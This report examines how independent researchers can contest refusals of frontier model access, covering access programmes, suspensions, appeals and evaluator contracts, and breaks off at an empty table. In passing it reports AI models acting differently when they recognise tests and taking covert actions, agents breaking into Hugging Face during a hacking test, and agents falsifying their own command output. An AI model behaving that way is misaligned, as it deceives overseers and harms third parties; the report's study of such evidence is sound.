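# Legal routes for independent researchers to challenge refusals of frontier model access

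## What access researchers seek, how it is refused, and what an appeal needs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build these systems and keep much of how they work private. Outside researchers want to know whether the models are safe, fair and as capable as their developers claim, but much of that work needs the developer's cooperation. The developer can reject a request, leave it unanswered, grant less access than the researcher asked for, or withdraw access later. The legal question is whether the researcher can obtain written reasons and then have someone other than the developer review the decision.

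Researchers who are refused access cannot realistically build a substitute. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and that cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. The leading companies also run internal models more capable than any they offer to the public.

The researchers concerned are academics, non-profit evaluators, journalists and unaffiliated individuals. Academics work in universities that have their own rules about AI tools. Evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, often test models under an agreement with the developer. Journalists and unaffiliated individuals mostly have the same access as any customer, and schemes for researchers can easily leave them out. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes,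 six of them run by developers, and found that half admitted only certain types of institution. The forum essay *Model access for third-parties*, from mid-2026, lists more than a dozen kinds of outsider who might need the same models as developers' own staff, including grantmakers but not journalists.

### Three kinds of access

Black-box access lets a researcher send inputs to a model and read its outputs. This is enough to test how often a chatbot will help write malware once the user rephrases the request. Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. The extent of black-box access varies. For its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access through an API, an interface that lets one program query another. It received the final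 model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI's list of what it provided did not include weights or activations.

White-box access gives researchers the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the values computed as it processes an input) and its architecture. With these, a researcher can investigate whether a model internally registers that it is being tested when its written reasoning never mentions a test. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as training data, source code, logs and documentation. A researcher needs this kind of access to check whether a model did well on an exam because the questions were in its training data.

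More of one kind of access does not make up for the lack of another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) matches testing techniques to the access each requires. Test sets and hand-written attacks need only queries. Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and the study of a model's internal mechanisms need white-box access. Even complete white-box access does not let a researcher evaluate the training data. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the researcher can run any process on the model but cannot copy its weights. They say this permits every white-box technique that does not require a copy. A developer's fear that its weights will be stolen is therefore a reason to refuse a download, but it does not on its own justify refusing the research.

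How much access researchers need depends on the project. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study based on a literature analysis and interviews with AI researchers, found that lack of access frequently limits research and that the access required varies greatly between fields. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) examines how much access audits need. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that evaluators often lack information and time as well as model access.

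### Why evaluation awareness raises the stakes

Cen and Alur wrote that one strength of black-box audits is that their results are faithful to how a system behaves in practice. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) disputes this for the newest models. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deception, wrote the piece in May 2026 with AVERI, the auditing group to which Brundage belongs. The piece is about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and adapt its behaviour. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the tester records good behaviour, and the outputs alone may not reveal the mistake.

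Apollo's main evidence comes from an experiment that tested whether editing the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 changed how often it took covert actions. Removing passages in which the model reasoned about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Standard black-box access does not let a researcher edit a model's reasoning. Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on its model Mythos Preview. Tools that read the model's activations detected unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, while the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%, so a tester with only the text would have missed most of it.

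Apollo concludes from this that evaluators need access to at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and activations. It also proposes that outside evaluators get the functional equivalent of whatever kind of access the developer's own testers relied on, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

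The figures support only part of the conclusion. They show that o3 behaved worse when it did not reason about being tested, which is a serious problem for black-box results but does not make them worthless. Apollo's advice that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and material is a precaution, not a finding. The o3 experiment needed editable reasoning, which a developer could offer without opening the weights. Apollo is also one of the organisations that would receive the access it recommends. The argument still matters to anyone contesting a refusal. Developers, or outsiders working with their permission, produced all of this evidence, so a researcher without permission cannot repeat the experiments on the same models. The parity proposal would also give a reviewer something definite to check, namely whether the developer's own staff used the access it denied the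 applicant.

### Five forms of refusal

A refusal here means any decision that leaves a researcher without the access they sought. The most obvious form is outright rejection. In September 2026, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the two companies would not let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with far more influence than a doctoral student, test their new models. It was reportedly the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined.

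Silence is harder to contest because, unless a rule sets a date after which it counts as a refusal, the applicant can only keep waiting. Lavinda had been awarded a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team and asked the university, whose policy required review of even free AI tools, whether the team could use it. The system issued a ticket, but 18 days later Lavinda had received no substantive answer. The silence came from a university rather than a developer, and Lavinda says it does not amount to a rejection.

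A developer may also grant only part of a request. In November 2026, Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI as embedded evaluators. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account.

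Suspension interrupts access that people already have. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026, days after unveiling them, to comply with a US government directive that blocked their use by foreign nationals. Two weeks later, the government allowed Mythos 5 back for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Revocation ends access with no promise of return. According to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models*, OpenAI and Anthropic opened less restricted versions of their models to each other for joint safety tests, and Anthropic later withdrew some of OpenAI's access to its models over its terms of service. OpenAI said the withdrawal was unrelated to the tests.

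Most of these cases involve governments or large companies. Refusals of individual researchers probably attract less notice, and evaluators have a motive to keep quiet about their own. In the comments beneath *Model access for third-parties*, one participant defended METR for saying little about any special access, arguing that other groups would start asking developers for the same at a time when outsiders are "relying solely on their goodwill". Others in the thread thought this self-defeating.

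### What an appeal needs

To have any effect, an appeal needs someone under a duty, an identifiable decision, reasons tied to a rule, an independent reviewer and a remedy. A hypothetical appeal by Apollo in its dispute with OpenAI is a useful case for applying these requirements.

An appeal against OpenAI would have to identify a duty that the company had broken. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, but that pledge may not be enforceable. The terms of OpenAI's pilot with Apollo are narrower, limiting access to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which cites TechCrunch. A reviewer who could enforce only those terms could not award Apollo the access Altman described. Researchers without an agreement have even less to rely on.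 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) makes a similar complaint about official testing, saying that the UK institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5 and that OpenAI had no obligation to listen to the institute's evaluators.

Neither OpenAI nor Apollo Research has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI turned down, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Without a dated request and a dated answer, a reviewer would have only a general grievance to consider and no decision to overturn. Many other gaps in access also arise without an application that the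 developer could refuse. A developer may never release its best model, release it months late or price it beyond a researcher's means.

The pilot does better on reasons for refusal. OpenAI may withhold material on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but it agreed not to conceal data merely because it could be unfavourable to the company. A third party could check a decision against that rule if OpenAI explained how the rule applied to the item. For example, someone could verify the explanation "This log contains credentials for our servers", but not the single word "security", which OpenAI could give whether the material was dangerous to release or merely embarrassing.

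An appeal must also be decided by someone other than the company that refused access. A company can reconsider in good faith, and often will, but it still has the same interests as when it refused. Chen invited Apollo to ask for more access, but Apollo would have to ask OpenAI, which also selects the employees Apollo may speak to and can redact confidential information from its final report.

Finally, an appeal needs a remedy that arrives in time. The pilot runs for four months, so a ruling in Apollo's favour in the fifth month would not give it access unless the reviewer could also extend the work. Apollo does have the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Nightingale, a non-profit concerned with AI safety, expects that Apollo will probably have to report that it could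 not reach a conclusion. Apollo could then at least tell readers why, though its original question would remain unanswered.

### Why it matters who decides

Whether the law supplies these five things depends heavily on who made the decision. A public body has only the powers that law gives it, and courts can check that it has stayed within them. It must commonly give reasons too. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires a federal agency to state its grounds briefly when it denies a written request in a proceeding. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the administration's duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though courts often require them where fairness demands it.

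A private company, by contrast, may choose whom to deal with and need not explain the choice, unless a contract or statute limits that freedom. For access to frontier models, a contract is usually the only possible limit. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers grant non-public access through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A researcher who is refused therefore has little chance of showing that the developer treated a similar applicant better.

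During 2026 it became hard to tell whether the company or the government was deciding who got access to a model in the United States. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June, only customers approved by the Trump administration could use it, and OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default. By July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher left off such a list would first have to establish who made the decision. If officials made it, public law may offer a way to challenge it. If the company made it and officials only advised, the researcher would have to rely on contract and statute. The executive order behind the vetting framework described developers' participation as voluntary, which could allow the company and the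 government to each claim that the other made the decision.

Even when a public body refuses access, a court will usually review whether the refusal was lawful rather than decide the request afresh. Suppose a regulator refuses a university team access to a model's activations because it fears someone will steal the weights. In judicial review, the court asks whether the regulator had the power to refuse, followed a fair procedure, considered what it was required to consider and reached a conclusion that a reasonable authority could reach. The judges may think the fear exaggerated and still uphold the refusal. If the team wins, the court will normally set the decision aside and send it back to the regulator, which may refuse again on better grounds.

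In a review on the merits, the reviewing body decides afresh whether the team should have the access. It can weigh the security evidence itself and replace the first decision with its own, for example by allowing the team to run its experiments remotely without being able to copy the model. This is closer to what a refused researcher wants, but it requires much more of the reviewer, who must be able to judge technical security claims and must see the confidential material they rest on.

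## Developers' access programmes and their internal appeals

Researchers usually make their first request to the developer, through an online form. OpenAI and Anthropic both run researcher access programmes, which mainly provide API credits for their models. A rejected applicant loses this subsidy but can still buy the same black-box access at the ordinary price. A suspended account or a withdrawn permission is more serious, because the researcher cannot regain access just by paying.

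The table compares the two programmes, using OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | People affiliated with a university or other research organisation, and non-profits that do research | Researchers on AI safety and alignment topics that Anthropic considers high priority |
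| Award | Up to $1,000 of credit, valid for a year | $1,000 of credit, or more in rare cases |
| Information required | The research question and the planned use of OpenAI's products | Details of the team and the research topic |
| Review dates | March, June, September and December | First Monday of each month |
| Answer to a rejected applicant | An email after the review, with no promise of reasons | No reply and no explanation |
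| Next step | No appeal mentioned | A new application after "significant time"; no appeal mentioned |

### One application to each company

Suppose a doctoral student wants to test whether chatbots write phishing emails more readily in Kiswahili than in English, and applies to both companies on 1 April. OpenAI will not review the application until June. Its staff then judge whether the proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities, and check "the legitimacy of the applicant & their research institution" to prevent fraud. If they approve it, the credit arrives roughly four to six weeks later, so the student might start work in late July or August. An unaffiliated researcher with the same proposal could not apply.

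If OpenAI rejects the student, the student can at least argue from a published standard. OpenAI's application portal lists the research areas that interest the company, including "misuse potential", which covers ways of probing a model for harmful uses. A phishing study plainly falls within that area. But to make this argument, the student would need to know that OpenAI had rejected the proposal as irrelevant, and OpenAI promises only to notify applicants after the review, not to give reasons.

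Anthropic reviews the application within five weeks and does not list an affiliation among its requirements. However, it does not say which safety topics it considers high priority, so the student cannot tell in advance whether phishing in Kiswahili is one of them. No answer after the monthly review means that Anthropic has refused, so the student can at least work out roughly when the refusal happened.

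Anthropic's terms make a refusal hard to challenge. Anthropic reserves "the right to reject submissions for any reason" and tells applicants that it "will not be able to provide explanations for each individual applicant". If a company may reject for any reason, a refusal can break almost no rule, so even a sympathetic outside reviewer with the whole file could find little basis for overturning it.

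Other developers have offered less, or offered help to a different group. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) compared six developers in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation. They found no researcher access programme at Google as of August 2024. Cohere, a Canadian developer, offered grants and model access to researchers from universities and other institutions who aimed to release a "peer-reviewed scientific artifact". Applicants had to describe their goals, their background and the models they would study, but Cohere gave no timetable for its decision. The scheme would have suited a student writing for a journal but not a journalist running the same test for a newspaper.

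None of these schemes is designed for deeper access. Anthropic's programme covers only its standard models, and the company keeps non-public ones for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships". It does not direct applicants to a form for joining those partnerships. The student could ask by email, but no rule would require the company to treat the email as an application. Researchers therefore have the least formal procedure to rely on when they seek the white-box and pre-release access that they cannot buy elsewhere.

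### Suspensions and account appeals

Winning the credit would not protect the student from a ban. Developers' usage policies forbid generating harmful material, and the student cannot test phishing emails without asking a model for some. OpenAI and Anthropic both apply their ordinary policies to award-holders. Anthropic adds that its Trust & Safety team will act whenever an organisation's prompts reach its "violation rate thresholds", but it does not give the figures.

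A safety researcher who has received a warning or suspension from OpenAI and believes the company made an error can appeal through its help centre. The FAQ does not specify who reads these appeals, how long they take or whether the answer will include reasons. Its wording also leaves the grounds uncertain, and OpenAI itself decides what "in error" means. The student's prompts really did ask for phishing emails, so the student has no case if the phrase means only that OpenAI misread what happened, but a good one if it also covers a failure to recognise legitimate research.

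At Anthropic, a student could seek an exemption from the usage policy in advance, but only if they already collaborate closely with an Anthropic employee, who has to start the internal approval process. A student without such a contact cannot apply, so Anthropic never has to issue a refusal. The company directs people who study jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to its bug bounty scheme, which rewards them for finding flaws but covers only part of safety research.

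Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended good-faith researchers without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. They also had a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes, and said that applicants without connections might hear nothing. These observations came from informal discussions among the 23 authors and their colleagues, so they show that the problems existed but not how common they were. One author, Reid Southen, had also co-written the work that the paper cites for the suspensions. Favouritism at OpenAI remains unproven, but Anthropic's written conditions for exemptions now include a connection with staff.

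According to Harrington and Vermeulen, the paper's survey of company practices found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research, although suspensions in general seemed fairly rare. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund while their owners were testing whether its image generator would produce potentially copyright-infringing pictures.

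Harrington and Vermeulen also compared what companies told the people they penalised. OpenAI linked users to an appeals process but did not justify its decision in the specific case. Google explained why it had blocked a particular prompt, but Harrington and Vermeulen could not establish whether users could appeal. They found both points unclear at Anthropic. An appeal is of limited use when the company gives no reasons, because the researcher has to guess which prompts led to the penalty and defend the whole project.

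The risk of suspension also affects research that no company penalises. Longpre and colleagues pointed out that researchers need the same accounts for their other projects, so one ban can halt several studies. To avoid a ban, some may choose milder prompts, or study text when images would be more revealing. Even a generous appeals process would not recover the study they abandoned, because they never receive a refusal to appeal.

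### Changes since 2024

In 2024, according to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI processed applications within four to six weeks and did not reply to unsuccessful applicants. It now promises every applicant an email, but decisions may take longer because it reviews applications only once a quarter.

An earlier version of Anthropic's *How can I access the Claude API for alignment research purposes* told researchers to email a few sentences about their plans, with links to their profiles and previous work, and promised that the company would contact them "within a few business days". Anthropic substantially revised the programme in July 2024. Applicants now know when the review takes place, but Anthropic does not message most of those it rejects.

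Harrington and Vermeulen recommended fast-track appeals for researchers because they assumed ordinary customer support would be too slow or too unfamiliar with research. OpenAI still sends suspended researchers through its general help centre. Longpre and colleagues wanted companies either to provide transparent recourse or to let universities and non-profits authorise researchers' accounts. Under the current terms of both programmes, the developer alone chooses who receives credit.

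### Trusted access for cyber and biology research

Trusted access programmes give approved users capabilities that a developer restricts for everyone else. OpenAI trains its ordinary models to decline clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and uses automated classifiers to look for suspicious activity. These measures can also obstruct people who search for security flaws in order to fix them. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offers people doing security work a way round the restrictions. Researchers who need an even more permissive model can "express interest" in an invitation-only programme. The outcome of an expression of interest is even harder to contest than that of an application, because OpenAI has not undertaken to make a decision.

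OpenAI has widened the scheme in stages. In April 2026 it introduced a more permissive model for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and said it expected onboarding to take time. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) quotes Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, as telling reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers", but OpenAI still had to decide who would get the model first. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that frontier models were still declining many requests from people who defend computer systems. On 10 August OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber and added two access tiers, including Daybreak Blue, to Daybreak, its programme for these defenders.

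Around 19 August, people OpenAI had already approved lost access to Daybreak Blue. The forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* contains more than a dozen posts about it. One user had completed verification on 11 August, another had held trusted access for over a month, and a third had had it for one day. OpenAI's website showed them a prompt to start verification, as if they had never done it. Several wrote that they got no warning.

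A notice posted later in the thread on OpenAI's behalf attributed the loss to "a technical issue" that had affected "a limited set of users", without giving a number. By OpenAI's account, nobody had judged these people unsuitable. The notice told them to verify themselves again and said that the company had emailed them instructions and its teams were ready to help.

The remedy failed for many of those who posted. Some could not start the new verification. Others completed the identity check, run by a service called Persona, but OpenAI's system then rejected them. One user described failing three times and then being blocked from trying again. Another reported that the system still listed their account as eligible but showed a message that they were "not eligible for Persona cyber verification".

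In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue, re-verification now says ineligible* (2026), a user reports that customer support confirmed a technical fault had removed their access and advised them to reapply. The new application came back as ineligible. Support then said it could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result, which it called a "definitive eligibility result". Another user in the thread exchanged more than 20 messages with an AI support system and concluded that OpenAI would not change their status, tell them what it was or explain why it had changed.

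These accounts are unverified and come from people with a reason to complain. Neither thread includes a message from anyone who regained access, but people whose second verification worked had less reason to post, so it is impossible to tell from the threads how many users OpenAI shut out permanently. The accounts are, however, consistent with one another and with OpenAI's own notice on how users lost access.

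The technical fault explains why these users lost access, but not why the second check found some of them ineligible. Because of its own fault, OpenAI asked users to verify again and so made a new decision about each of them. The users report receiving no specific reason for that decision. They could contact support, but they say support had no power to correct the outcome. An effective appeal would have let someone look at the earlier approval and reinstate it unless there was new evidence against the user.

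OpenAI was clearer about another condition of the same programme. Mitchell (2026), in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access*, reported in July that individual members had to secure their accounts with a hardware-backed passkey, a login credential tied to a physical device. Anyone who had not done so by 1 September would return to default access. Because members knew the rule and the deadline, anyone OpenAI removed despite setting up a passkey in time could point to a specific mistake.

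Researchers with trusted access also have to watch for rule changes. The terms in OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Biology Research* let the company change the conditions by posting an update online, and a customer who keeps using the programme accepts them. Changes apply "prospectively only", which gives the customer an argument if OpenAI later tries to penalise earlier work under a new rule. The customer must also cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties arising from use of the credentials in breach of the terms, which can cost a laboratory far more than a credit award is worth.

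### Researchers whom the programmes leave out

Eligibility rules exclude some researchers before their applications are considered. OpenAI's credit programme excludes people without an affiliation, and neither company will give credit to applicants in countries where its API is unavailable. Anthropic's programme also excludes every field outside safety and alignment, although researchers in other fields may buy access. An appeal would help these researchers only if the reviewer could question the eligibility rules.

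Even successful applicants may depend heavily on the company they are studying. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the three published joint testing exercises of an international network of AI safety institutes. African participants often supplied data, language knowledge and test questions, while institutions elsewhere controlled the computing power and access to the models. For a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and there is no record that Kenya ran the models.

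The doctoral student's phishing study would resemble the work that Kenya contributed, except that the student would run the tests. A credit award would make this possible for a while. Adan and colleagues count such credits as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. By contrast, they treat a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator holds for the funded period. They report that evaluators who designed a project without controlling its infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. That result follows partly from their definitions, since they regard an evaluator as independent only if it can run adversarial tests without endangering its access. The definition is still fair for this student, whose tests could lead the provider to close the account.

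A flat award also buys less research in some places than in others. Adan and colleagues cite work showing that speakers of languages with little training data pay more for each unit of useful output, and that dollar prices expose them to exchange-rate swings. The student's $1,000 would probably cover fewer comparisons in Kiswahili than in English. Their study cannot show how often developers reject African applicants, because it covers projects that left enough of a public record to analyse, and a project that ended with an unanswered application leaves almost none.

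Having an outside body choose the researchers removes only part of a developer's control over access. Through the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, researchers could apply to the National Science Foundation, a public funder, for credits donated by developers. Harrington and Vermeulen found that OpenAI had given $1 million for work that included safety and evaluations. Anthropic had given credits for ten researchers on climate-related projects and had ruled out evaluations of its own model, Claude. The Foundation could therefore choose among applicants but could not award Anthropic's credits for an evaluation of Claude.

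### The developers' case for discretion

Developers defend their discretion by pointing to fraud, misuse and the number of applications. OpenAI checks applicants and their institutions because credits are worth money and some people will invent a research project to get them. A detailed explanation of a failed identity check could show an impostor what to fix before trying again, which is a good reason to keep some security checks confidential. That reason does not apply to decisions about research priorities, because a fraudster gains little from learning that a topic was out of scope.

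The danger of misuse is greatest in cyber research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) warns that attackers will use AI "at unprecedented speed and scale" and argues for giving trusted defenders advanced capabilities first. Harrington and Vermeulen accept that a safety researcher and a malicious user can look the same to a developer that sees only their prompts. This justifies automatic suspensions while the developer investigates. It is also a reason to have appeals, where the researcher can provide evidence that the prompts do not contain, such as a study protocol, an ethics approval or a supervisor who will vouch for the work.

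Developers have relaxed their enforcement when they could control the setting. At the DEF CON security conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Cohere and Anthropic supplied models for a public testing event with 2,244 participants. The organisers used secure laptops and a procedure for reporting flaws, and the companies provided special connections that would not ban people for inappropriate prompts. The event shows that companies can separate authorised testing from ordinary use when they plan for it. But a conference hall is easier to supervise than researchers around the world, so the same exemption might not be safe for every researcher.

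Limited staff is the most persuasive argument against requiring the credit programmes to offer individual decisions and appeals. Anthropic says it receives thousands of applications a month, and sometimes thousands in a week. Writing an individual decision and reconsidering it on appeal could cost a substantial part of a $1,000 award. A standard message giving the ground for refusal, such as an unsupported country or a topic outside the priorities, would cost much less and show applicants whether it was worth trying again.

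This argument is weaker for people who lose access a company had approved. The company has already checked them, they may have built their work around the permission, and they cannot buy an equivalent at the standard price. OpenAI described those who lost Daybreak Blue in August as a limited group and told them its teams were on standby. It could have given those teams the power to restore the approvals its own fault had removed.

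## Access contracts with evaluators the developer selects

Developers choose the few organisations that get the deepest access to frontier models. The developer and evaluator negotiate a contract that sets out what the evaluator may examine, whom it may speak to and what it may publish. The developer can refuse something at every stage, usually without making anything like a formal decision.

### How a negotiated evaluation works

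A developer first selects its evaluators, and at this stage it can refuse an organisation by never approaching it. Developers tend to return to evaluators they have worked with before. METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, and three-week attempts to defeat the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess, and potential conflicts of interest.

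The parties then agree on the scope and the access list. A developer can refuse a question by leaving it out of scope, or accept the question and withhold the material needed to answer it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that, by default, the company gives evaluators models intended for the public, and deeper access when an evaluation requires it. The company offers to pay all its evaluators, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on results.

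Confidentiality clauses can cover more than the developer's secrets. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its evaluator contracts, which define confidential information to include the contract's terms and the evaluator's own results from any model still unreleased on the proposed publication date. If an evaluator tests a model with and without its safeguards in May, and OpenAI releases only the version with safeguards in June, this part of the definition would still cover the results from the other version in July, but not those from the released one. Another excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will probably have been replaced.

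After granting access, OpenAI can still refuse publication when it reviews the draft. Under one contract excerpt, an evaluator may publish non-commercial research if it reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI could therefore block a paper that contains no confidential information. The company says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit it to those grounds.

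Developers' control over publication varies. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had the final say over what went into its system cards, the documents it issues with new models, but that evaluators could publish tests of a released model without approval if they had run them independently. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating developer, the developers approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The developers could therefore block the disclosure of particular facts, but METR decided the conclusions.

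An evaluator can also refuse to assess a model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Refusing keeps an evaluator's name off work it does not trust, but the evaluator also gives up its access.

### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking abilities. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their access grew from two planned days at OpenAI to six days over three visits.

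The agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked the investigators to add. It did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. The investigators could request datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems or query the main model involved. OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to that model.

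On their first visit, the evaluators received about 80 transcripts of agents' work. They asked for more and got about 200, along with a full copy of the message board the agents had used, which arrived late on the last day. In their draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a much broader set of data, but said they could also proceed with what they had if they described its limits. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data, saying that assembling the rest would take substantial time.

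During the second visit, the investigators measured what was missing by taking 100 random messages from the board, identifying 15 that concerned the Hugging Face attack, and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. The agents in the final collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

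The investigators learned from the extra transcripts that agents had falsified the recorded output of some of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. A report published after the second visit would not have included this finding.

OpenAI had no apparent duty to provide the later data. The investigators' main advantage was that they could estimate how much data was missing and intended to publish the estimate, which would have weakened a report that OpenAI presumably wanted people to believe. They could make that estimate only because OpenAI had already given them the message board. A researcher who has received nothing has no comparable way to show what is missing. It also mattered that OpenAI checked the estimate and acted on the result, even though it reflected poorly on the company's first selection.

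OpenAI controlled which non-public information the investigators could publish, except for the inquiry's general scope and terms. Their private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report notes it.

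Wijk and colleagues also disclose a pressure that did not come from a contract. They knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. In September, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for the inquiry and requested an answer by the 24th. A senator's letter can draw public attention to a refusal, but it does not by itself compel a company to explain one.

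### The September pledges and the evaluators' letter

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company and have access to some of its internal systems. According to Reuters, he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later, and Altman had already pledged the "employee-like access" discussed earlier.

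Evaluators set out minimum conditions that month in a public letter, which more than 200 researchers signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter asks for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The first two conditions resemble what the chief executives had promised. The third addresses a gap in those pledges, which do not stop a developer that dislikes a report from choosing another evaluator for the next assessment.

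The terms discussed in the negotiations that followed were less generous. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators' staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working inside two developers at once. The second measure would hurt an organisation such as METR, which works with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

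Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

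The unnamed sources may have described bargaining positions that did not last, and one of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic's own answer is better evidence than these accounts. A right to approve reports is editorial control, so the company's policy for newcomers departs from Amodei's pledge even if Anthropic rarely uses that right. The policy also favours evaluators that Anthropic already knows. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is to be Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, but at the time of the announcement Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. It is unclear which of the two policies applies to Faculty.

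### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit AI research group, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pact. The table draws on quotations and commentary in the newsletter thezvi, which reproduces much of what OpenAI and Apollo announced.

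| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
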